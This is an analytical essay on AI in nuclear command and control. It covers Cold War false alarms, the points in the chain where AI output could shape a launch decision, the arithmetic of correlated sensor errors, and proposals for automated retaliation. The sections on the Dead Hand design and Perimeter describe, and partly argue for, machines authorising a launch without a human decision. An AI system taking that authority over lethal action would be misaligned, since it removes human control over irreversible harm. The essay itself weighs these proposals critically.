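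Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. Afterwards it got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Before that centre opened, test data entered the system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, although the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) records that a general was overseeing the work both times. Staff recognised the first error at once.

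In another well-known story, a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning, and he was one minute from telephoning President Carter. Robert Gates recounts it in his memoirs, having heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979 when it published its documents in 2012, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the fault behind it replaced zeros with 2s, which could easily produce the 2,200 missiles in the story. Gates, who blamed an exercise tape, may have merged the two events.

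### The faulty chip of 1980

The alarm of June 1980 is the best documented of the five. The SAC controller's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. He telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of any launch. In under two minutes he had also sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start engines, as his instructions required for any indication of attack. SAC's screen showed a much larger attack six minutes after the first display, and false missiles appeared on screens at the Pentagon after 12 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter.

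Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and SAC and the Pentagon received those readings directly, separately from NORAD's processed messages. The numbers also jumped about in a way they would not in a real attack, and they differed between command posts.

The incident still took 32 minutes to close, partly because of the procedure. The Pentagon's duty officer moved the conference up a level so that everyone would know there was no threat. But that step automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the President's emergency command aircraft had already taxied into position when the senior watch officer told its crew to wait.

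Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD continually sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. A software patch installed after the first alarm did not stop the false attack from appearing again, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

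NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages and changed the test format. The command centres opened a permanent voice link. New instructions also required SAC's controllers, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

### Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 command centre near Moscow. By his own account he was an engineer who was rostered for that role only a couple of times a month, so the officer on duty that night knew the system's weaknesses unusually well. He reasoned that nobody would begin a war with only five missiles, and another group of operators told him they had registered none.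 He judged the alarm false within minutes, but told the BBC in 2013 that about 23 minutes had passed before he could be sure. Sunlight on clouds had registered on the satellites as missile exhaust.

Retellings differ on what Petrov did. According to RTVI's summary, Orlando says he did nothing, while Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) say in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. The second version matches Petrov's own account. He passed a report up the chain of command with his assessment that the alarm was false.

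Both accounts' further claim, that a Soviet counter-strike would almost certainly have followed if Petrov had reported an attack, is much less well supported. Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors and the General Staff would have had to act on his report while their ground radars still showed nothing. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have waited for further confirmation. But the autumn of 1983 was unusually tense, and nobody can know how they would have interpreted his report.

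### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators reported an object that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the warning went up to the General Staff. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes, until they could tell it was not heading for Russia. Little is publicly known about who was on shift.

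Norway had notified Moscow of the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. His remark is the main basis for the popular claim that he was minutes from ordering retaliation, but opening the briefcase, if he did so, was not an order to fire.

### How much was human judgement

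Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the output of faulty equipment. Huessy uses their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to argue that claims of near-disaster are greatly exaggerated. On 13 June 1980 Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. But six days earlier he had told Carter that the false alarms weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. He had also advised making the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

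In the two American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warning against other sources. Without the direct sensor displays, the SAC controller of June 1980 would have had only a screen showing many missiles and a colleague on the telephone who disagreed. Much of what is usually credited to judgement was therefore due to redundancy. Judgement still mattered because somebody had to compare the sources, and SAC did not require that comparison before alerting bombers until after the machine had failed. Petrov relied more on his own reasoning, since the radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. A practical test for an AI tool on a watch floor is what other information the officer could still compare its output with.

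The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured than the senators. He argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or alongside a real Soviet missile test, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician rather than the design of their organisation. His argument is hard to test because it depends on events that did not happen, but the two further mix-ups of test data in March 1980 support his point about learning.

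The record also gives little evidence of how well officers would recognise a real attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences over possible threats, none of which was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead staff to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether controllers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed. They recommended that the commander who judges whether an attack is under way should not be responsible for responding to it.

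### Crew schedules as a test case

A missile base might want an AI model to draft next month's crew roster, a seemingly administrative job that units have long done with ordinary software. The model would need data on who is qualified, who is on leave and who is temporarily barred from nuclear duty, which may include medical information.

The finished roster would also show how ready the force is. Huessy counts 45 launch control centres. If two officers staff each one for 24 hours at a time, a 30-day month requires 2,700 individual alerts. If each officer stood eight a month, the Air Force would need about 338 officers. If only 308 were available, each would have to stand nearly nine. These staffing figures are illustrative, but anyone who obtained the real ones could work out how close the force was to running short of officers. Replacing names with code numbers would protect the officers'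 privacy but would not prevent this calculation.

Changes in the roster could reveal even more, because a sudden cancellation of leave or extra crews on standby at several bases might show that a state was raising its alert level before announcing anything. Intelligence services look for such signs. In the early 1980s the KGB told its officers in London to watch for unusual numbers of lit windows at government buildings as possible evidence of preparations for war.

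A combined roster of this kind is launch-relevant data because it shows the status of the forces. A mistake in it could also put a suspended officer on alert, or leave a launch control centre with only one person entitled to act. A model that schedules kitchen staff at the same base would raise few of these concerns, unless someone also gave it the dates when missile crews needed meals.

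## Which uses of AI can affect a launch decision

A useful way to judge how much a proposed use of AI could matter is to ask whether its output can change the leader's understanding of events, the options on offer, the time available, or the order itself. The kind of software is a poor guide, as the crew roster example suggests.

Possible uses of AI in a nuclear command range from mundane office tasks to the decision to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives auto-complete in an officer's word processor as a mundane example, and nobody objects to that. No serious proposal would hand the launch decision to a computer. Most of the uses worth arguing about lie between these two. According to the same article, outsiders do not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular nuclear command task, so the public record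 consists mainly of plans, contracts and officials' remarks.

In the table, eight uses appear in rough order of rising consequence. The ranking is an analytical aid and has no official standing.

| Use of AI | What the output can change | What could expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | The picture, through reports on which forces are ready | An inspection or a failed part |
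| Network defence | The time available, and the picture if a sensor link goes down | A lost link, or an intruder whom staff find by other means |
| Message routing | The time available | A late or missing message in a drill |
| Intelligence fusion | The picture | An analyst who returns to the original reports |
| Early warning | The picture and the time available | A second sensor that disagrees |
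| Strike planning and targeting | The options | A planner or lawyer who checks the assumptions |
| Recommendations to the leader | The options, and how the leader compares them | An adviser who disagrees during the conference |
| Execution | The order itself | Possibly nothing before launch |

The table's ranking has exceptions. A routing fault that delays an order during an attack could matter more than a planning error found in peacetime. A use can also move up the table when someone passes its output on. For example, a maintenance forecast becomes part of the leader's picture of the situation once a commander quotes it in a readiness briefing.

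### What the commands want

In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he gave the example of a President asking him how to carry out a course of action, and said he would much rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted surveillance reports handled faster and quicker answers about the state of his own forces. He said STRATCOM did not have, and never would have, an equivalent of the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

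TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports these remarks along with those of Air Force and Space Force officers at a conference that year. Major General Ty Neuman, the chief planner at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3. He said speed was probably the most critical reason. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force was more cautious and called for robust testing, validation and oversight.

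Cotton's written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, went a little further than his talks. He told senators that STRATCOM needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification, and he saw a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". That sounds like more than office efficiency, but he named no system or date in the passage. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described integrating AI as one of several modernisation efforts in August 2026. He listed it alongside the overhaul of NC3, so the remark does not show that the AI is going into NC3.

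Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear effort they mentioned as still moving was the use of AI in cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The two accounts are compatible because the officers described what they would like, while Scharre and Depp described where the effort goes. The second account offers limited reassurance, because planning and intelligence analysis supply much of what a President would hear in a slow-moving crisis, whether or not anyone labels the software nuclear.

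### Maintenance, networks and messages

The Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, has been on alert for 55 years. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), the general in charge of Global Strike Command, counted 410 "age-out risks" that could affect whether the missiles are available, and reported that spare parts are hard to find as manufacturers drop out. Davis still reported that 98 percent of the missiles were ready for their mission. Rose wants AI to find trends in past data so that staff can replace parts and plan upgrades before anything breaks.

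If a maintenance model is wrong, staff replace a good part too early or a bad one too late. Either mistake leaves physical evidence, and there is usually time to correct it. Shanahan, who is wary of AI nearly everywhere else in the nuclear enterprise, sees clear value and minimal risk in some behind-the-scenes work, such as warhead design and weapon safety. In maintenance, an error common to the whole fleet would be the exception. A model that misjudged one component in every missile could lead a commander to take many sound missiles off alert together, or leave the President counting on missiles that would not fly.

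Network defence has become more urgent because, as Hays explains, engineers are replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems that attackers can reach in more ways. An AI tool can monitor far more traffic than a person and flag behaviour that resembles an intrusion, but it can miss an intruder who uses new methods. During a crisis, a false detection might be worse than a missed one. A tool with the power to disconnect suspicious equipment could cut off a working radar, leaving officers with one type of sensor when they need two. Officers might also mistake the supposed intrusion for the start of an attack. A tool that can only alert a technician would not disconnect the radar, but officers could still misread its false alarm as part of an attack.

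Neuman pictured AI routing messages from the leader to what he called the "shooter" by the fastest and most secure path. He argued that signals will travel in a hundred directions over links that an enemy may have compromised, and that no human operator could tell which to use. An order already takes several routes, and this redundancy protects it. The protection would remain if software added another route, but would be lost if software sent the order only by the route it judged best. A wrong choice could then delay the order until it was useless, or delay a message recalling bombers. The codes that expose forged orders don't help when a message fails to arrive.

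### Intelligence fusion

Fusion means combining reports from different sources into one account. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited bids for fusion software under the title *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The unit wants a tool that merges live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated view of space and missile threats. It says existing tools do not reliably distinguish closely spaced objects. It also wants the new tool to attribute events to particular actors and predict behaviour that human analysts would miss.

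The software must display its results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It must also handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute. Nobody can read at that rate, so the person at the screen will be judging the software's account of the data rather than the data itself. The unit also asks for visible reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where each item came from. An analyst with an hour could use that record to check a conclusion. The confidence scores are harder to trust because nobody can calibrate a score for nuclear attack against real cases. The same problem applies to the 99.9 percent figure that popular accounts attach to the Thule alarm of 1960.

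Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) also reports that the alerts must work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, and in an automated arrangement. The same product could therefore inform a careful analyst or trigger another machine. Approving the software would not settle how the alerts are used, and that choice matters more than the software's average accuracy.

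Language models could enter intelligence work with less notice, since US federal agencies are already trying them out for general use. Shanahan considers today's models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. He worries more that errors will cascade. Suppose an image model labels some covered trucks "probable missile launchers", a language model drops the word "probable" from its summary, and a third model treats the launchers as a sign of mobilisation. Each step looks reasonable given its input. An adversary could also start such a chain of errors with a faked recording of a political leader, one of the deceptions Shanahan expects.

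### Early warning and the arithmetic of false alarms

The main argument for AI in early warning is that it could reduce false alarms. Besides the Northrop Grumman classifier for missile tracks, Agahi describes two possibilities. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or it could check the readings for odd patterns that point to a broken sensor. A tool of the second kind, monitoring NORAD's outgoing messages in June 1980, might have detected the erratic missile counts.

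Agahi mainly worries that software may recognise a launch without accounting for the political and military situation around it. In 1960, Air Marshal Slemon used information that no warning sensor supplied when he asked where Khrushchev was.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI that merged all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic exercise reproduces everything the sensors would report. That is probably right for a system that received only the data stream containing the simulation. But the radar sites were tracking no missiles that day. A model with its own link to the radars would have received contradictory evidence, and the result would have depended on which source it weighted more heavily.

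Keeping sources of warning separate matters because a single alarm can be weak evidence of an attack, even from a sensor that is rarely wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over 100 million such days, there would be about 100 attacks. The sensor would detect about 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm was real would be only about 1 percent.

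If a second sensor were just as good and made its mistakes independently, 98 of the 100 attacks would set off both sensors. The second sensor would also give a false alarm on only 1 of the 10,000 days when the first one does. When both sensors gave an alarm, the attack would be real 98 times out of 99, or about 99 percent of the time.

Finally, suppose one AI model processes both feeds, and whenever it misreads one, there is an even chance that it misreads the other. There would now be 5,000 days with two false alarms and still only 98 with two correct ones, so two alarms would imply about a 2 percent chance of attack. The officer's screen would look the same as it did with independent sensors, and an officer who assumed independence would be 99 percent sure of an attack.

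The general formula is:

chance of attack = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f × c)

Here p is the daily chance of attack, d is the chance that both sensors detect a real one, and f is the first sensor's daily false-alarm rate. The chance that the second sensor also gives a false alarm on a day when the first one does is c. Changing c alone gives these results.

| How often a false alarm on one feed comes with one on the other | Days with two false alarms, in 100 million | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
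|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 1 | about 99% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 10 | about 91% |
| 1 time in 100 | 100 | about 50% |
| 1 time in 2 | 5,000 | about 2% |

A lower error rate on each feed may not make up for errors that coincide. Suppose a supplier's model cuts false alarms on each feed tenfold, to 1 day in 100,000, but the errors still coincide half the time. Two alarms would then imply about a 16 percent chance of attack, and would still be much weaker evidence than two alarms from the older sensors. Evaluators would therefore have to measure how often the model is wrong about both feeds at once, not only its error rate on each.

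One remedy is to let AI process only one of the feeds. Another is to use a separate model for each feed, though two models trained on the same simulated attacks may well share blind spots. Officers could also keep direct access to the unprocessed readings, as Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had in 1980.

The example makes the existing system look more reliable than it is, because real sensors are never perfectly independent. In 1995, for instance, infrared satellites and radars could both have correctly reported a Norwegian research rocket even though no attack was under way. No one knows the true daily chance of attack either, and it must be higher in some weeks than in others.

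### Planning, recommendations and execution

Planning software changes the options that leaders and commanders choose from. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists uses such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile before a conflict and suggesting courses of action to commanders during one. No public document shows a language model writing American nuclear plans, but the Pentagon has hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype for planning military campaigns in general. It combines language models, simulations and war games played by software agents, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). Its first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The United States would be most likely to fight a nuclear-armed opponent in those regions.

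The claimed benefits of using AI for planning are speed and the ability to examine more options than a human staff could. A planning model can optimise for the wrong goal, such as the most damage to a target when the President cares more about ending the war. It can also leave out an option, which is hard to notice because reviewers normally look at what is on the list. If drafting takes two minutes instead of two hours, planners and lawyers may also spend less time on review, unless the commander sets aside time for it.

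Recommendations come closer to the decision because they favour one option. Cotton spoke of providing "actionable insights" and insisted that AI must never make the decision, but the two are hard to separate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain in which software does everything from processing the satellite data to giving the leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would technically still be in the loop, but would have only the information the system provided, and people under pressure tend to accept a machine's answer. A President could ask a human adviser for reasons, but machine learning finds correlations, so on its own it cannot give a causal explanation of why an attack seems likely or why one reply would end it.

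Software can recommend an option without using the word "recommend", for example by ranking three options by merit or showing one in green. A reviewer deciding whether a tool belongs in this class should look at the screen the adviser will see as well as the contract.

Officials state a firm limit on the use of AI in executing a launch order. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, said at the conference where Neuman spoke that the human who decides will always be the President. Neuman wanted a human in the loop partly because nobody could rely on the system's output if its data were corrupted. He described that person's job as making sure the transmitted data are "exactly right", which is narrower than judging whether the order makes sense. An AI error at this stage could alter or send an order, and the error could not be corrected once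 a missile was in flight. Whether a state should ever arrange for automatic retaliation is a separate dispute.

### Routes outside NC3

AI could shape a nuclear decision even if a state kept it out of NC3 altogether, because AI already plays a part in conventional war. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a nuclear war is far more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one.

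Military leaders credit Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone and satellite footage, with greatly shortening the time it takes to find and strike targets. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says many such claims remain untested and that errors can cascade until forces mistake civilians for targets. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. A strike that day on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The death toll alone cannot show how much the software contributed to the error, and human targeteers have made similar mistakes from bad intelligence. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, a comparable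 mistake might hit a headquarters or missile unit that also serves the opponent's nuclear forces. The opponent's leaders would then have to decide whether the strike was the start of an attempt to disarm them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also describes a similar hypothetical case in which an AI system has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support nuclear forces, the side that loses them could see a threat to its deterrent, even if neither side uses AI in its NC3.

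Missile defence is an obvious candidate for automation because it has to work quickly. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How AI Is Revolutionizing Defense*, the US Army wants AI to reduce the number of people needed to run Golden Dome, a planned homeland missile defence. Major General Frank Lozano, who manages the Army's missile programmes, expects set points at which the software must pass a decision back to a person. Wasting an interceptor may be a tolerable error, since it is not a nuclear weapon, but the faulty tracking data behind the error could also reach the officers who assess an attack. A mistaken AI estimate that the defences would stop most of the incoming missiles could also change a President's choices.

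Submarine detection can affect a launch decision because a government that trusts its missile submarines to stay hidden has less reason to fire early. Shanahan fears that AI could help a state track submarines and mobile launchers continuously, which would increase the temptation to strike first in a crisis. There is little published evidence of progress. CBN News' *Inside the Pentagon's Tech Disruptors* reports that the US Navy can now retrain its AI models for spotting underwater targets in under a week, down from more than six months. That figure comes from the company that supplied the software. It measures how quickly a model can be updated, not its detection range, and the underwater targets may not be submarines. Software also cannot extract a signal that no sensor has picked up. But a government that only suspected its submarines could be detected might still disperse its weapons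 or shorten its decision time.

### The "left of launch" argument

Military planners use "left of launch" for measures that stop a missile before it flies, such as sabotage, a cyberattack or an air strike on the launcher. The term refers to a timeline that runs from left to right, with these measures to the left of the launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces its first public use to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence. Interceptors are expensive and scarce, and a missile on the ground is a slower target than one in space.

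AI is relevant because such measures require knowing in advance which launcher is about to fire. Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract, sells software that predicts military events. Its adviser Stanley McChrystal, a retired general, has written that Rhombus forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security agencies did. Rhombus also says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases that might have looked like nuclear preparations was harmless. Both claims come from people with an interest in the product, but if the second is accurate, prediction can restrain a government as well as provoke it.

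The New Republic reports that one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. The magazine doubts that this is good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. The figure is even less informative than the magazine suggests, because it covers predictions of every kind. Under the assumptions of the false-alarm example, software that predicted "no attack" every morning would be right 99.9999 percent of the time and would be worthless. A commander needs to know how many of the launches the software predicted took place, and how many real ones it missed.

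Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the strategy itself. A 2019 Pentagon review of missile defence added attacks on launchers to interceptors and protective measures, which in her view created a first-strike capability and labelled it defence. She doubted that Russia and China would accept the American description. Defenders of the idea can answer that a government facing one or two North Korean missiles has different needs from one facing the Russian arsenal. But with more data, the sensors and prediction software used against North Korea could also be used against Russia. A state that expected to lose its missiles on the ground would have reason to fire them sooner.

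Prediction software could also change how officers interpret an ordinary warning. In the earlier calculation, one alarm meant about a 1 percent chance of attack because attacks were so rare. If officers relied on a prediction tool that put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 1,000 before any alarm, the same alarm would imply about a 91 percent chance. If the prediction were wrong, the assessment would be badly mistaken even if the sensor worked properly and the officers' arithmetic was correct, so inspecting the early-warning system would not reveal the error.

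## Whether retaliation should ever be automatic

American officials have promised that a person will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed writing that promise into law. A few strategists think keeping it could invite an attack. Deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that a first strike will bring retaliation, and an enemy may doubt this if it expects to kill the leader, cut the links to the forces or leave no time for an order. These strategists argue that a machine that would retaliate without the leader would make killing the leader pointless. If the enemy believed the machine would retaliate, it would not attack, and the machine would never have to fire.

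Automatic retaliation could also calm a crisis. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching before any missiles landed. But this works only if the automatic system also requires proof of an attack before it launches.

### The American proposal

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the time available for an American decision was shrinking. They quoted a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar.

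They set out four ways to respond. The United States could put missiles on roads and railways so that more would survive a first strike. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. It could station weapons close to its adversaries, so that those adversaries faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Or it could build an AI-based system to detect an attack, select a response the President had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. They conceded that nuclear war offers no equivalent of the repeated games through which a computer can master Go. Their main complaint, whichever solution the country chose, was that existing modernisation plans ignored the problem.

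The article drew heavy criticism. Lowther (2019) replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that sceptics expected AI to be perfect but did not hold people to that standard. In his view, layers of checks had prevented nuclear mistakes in the past, and an AI system would need such layers too.

The two men published a fuller design, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks in March 2024. A newly elected President would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the President the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. The President could switch to automatic mode in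 a crisis and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and the system would bring in a person if they disagreed.

Manual mode is decision support, and it addresses a real weakness in how Presidents prepare. According to Lowther and McGiffin, Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a President might not think hard about the options until an attack is under way. But a President could plan in peacetime without an automatic mode.

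Lowther and McGiffin say their design withholds decision-making authority from AI. That is true of the list of responses, which a person would choose, but in automatic mode software would determine whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were errors about whether an attack was under way.

### Perimeter

The nearest precedent is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Much of the public account comes from interviews with retired Soviet officials. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Combining his description with the one that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give produces this sequence:

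1. Soviet leaders activate the system, presumably in a crisis in which they fear losing control of their forces.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership through the General Staff.
4. If nobody answers, launch authority passes to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker, or to local commanders.
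5. Communication rockets take off and transmit the launch order to the remaining forces.

On this account, people act at the beginning and near the end, and the machine mainly determines when launch authority should pass to someone else. This makes Perimeter an automated form of predelegation. Public sources do not establish whether the officer in the bunker may refuse to launch.

Other accounts leave out some of these safeguards. In Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 version, loss of contact with the leadership is enough to launch the rockets, and they mention neither explosion sensors nor an officer. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would launch every remaining missile after detecting flashes and radioactivity. If loss of contact alone could trigger a launch, a severe communications failure during a crisis could start a nuclear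 war.

Perimeter may still be in service. The same article reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty". According to Lowther and McGiffin, Viktor Yesin, who commanded those forces in the 1990s, later said that it was working and had been improved. Russian officers have an interest in foreigners believing this, and it is not clear from either statement whether the improvements removed any of the people from the system.

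Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Moscow wanted Perimeter to discourage the United States from targeting Moscow's leaders, and to let those leaders absorb a first strike and still retaliate. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, gave ChinaTalk a different explanation, that Russia's leaders do not trust their own people to carry out a launch order. If the usual account is right, Perimeter still relies on an officer in a bunker, so distrust cannot be the whole reason.

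Perimeter is a poor precedent for the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose. As usually described, Perimeter responds only after explosions on home soil followed by silence from the leadership, so sunlight on a satellite's sensor could not set it off. The proposed American system would respond to weapons still in flight. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that it would be far more than a "dead man" switch.

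### North Korea's clause

Under North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, a nuclear strike must also follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers Kim Jong Un's system for commanding and controlling the nuclear forces. The strike would follow a plan decided in advance, with targets including the source of the attack and the enemy's command.

The clause does not mention a computer. It could mean that officers would carry out standing orders without waiting to hear from Kim, and no outsider knows what equipment or instructions exist to implement it. Its condition is easier to meet than Perimeter's because the command system need only be in danger and the attack need not be nuclear. A conventional missile that hit a headquarters during a limited war could be enough.

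### An experiment on automated threats

No state has openly used an automatic launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied this kind of threat with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other he announces that AI will launch a nuclear attack automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

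The researchers measured the threat's credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured willingness to back down by asking whether Britain should join in crossing it.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Credibility of the automated threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No difference; about 39 percent in both versions |
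| Willingness to back down | Higher; 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 percent | Slightly higher, but possibly by chance | Higher; support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This reduced the contrast between the two threats and may explain the weaker result on backing down.

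Oddly, the automated threat made Members of Parliament (MPs) more willing to give way without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Each MP also read both versions and could see what the researchers had changed, whereas each member of the public read only one.

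Even with automated retaliation, between 42 and 47 percent of participants in the first survey supported crossing Putin's line. The participants were also answering a questionnaire and faced no real nuclear threat. They had been told that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to persuade its opponent of that, which would be hard to prove without revealing how the system worked.

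The experiment also tested a different threat from the one Lowther and McGiffin want to make. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the Soviet system was defensive, while an automated threat could also protect a conquest. People tend to doubt that a leader would risk national destruction to keep Estonia, so automation could make that threat much more believable. They have less reason to doubt that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack on its own cities. The surveys are therefore better evidence that automation might tempt an aggressor than that a defender needs it.

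### False alarms and the chance to reconsider

The most obvious danger is that an automatic system would respond to an attack that was not happening. To prevent this, Lowther and McGiffin would require several algorithms to agree. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up, but the comparison holds only if the algorithms make different mistakes.

Suppose each of three algorithms would mistake 1 harmless event in 1,000 for an attack. If their errors were independent, all three would misread the same event 1 time in a billion. But if shared blind spots made the second algorithm wrong in half the cases where the first was wrong, and the third wrong in half the cases where both were, all three would misread 1 harmless event in 4,000.

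In 1979 there were, on average, about 127 routine warning conferences every 30 days. If the system stayed in automatic mode through a 30-day crisis with that many harmless events, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 1 in 8 million with independent errors and about 3 percent with the shared errors. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and tests on simulated attacks might not reveal it.

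Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, doubts that any such system could cope with the data it would receive in a crisis. He points out in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and that fighting could destroy the satellites and links that carry real information. Unlike a Go player, the system could not rely on having a complete and accurate picture. Designers could make it ignore gaps and contradictions, but then it might miss a real attack. They could instead make it call for a person whenever the data conflicted, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, but a real attack might well produce conflicting data, which would return the decision to a President with even less time.

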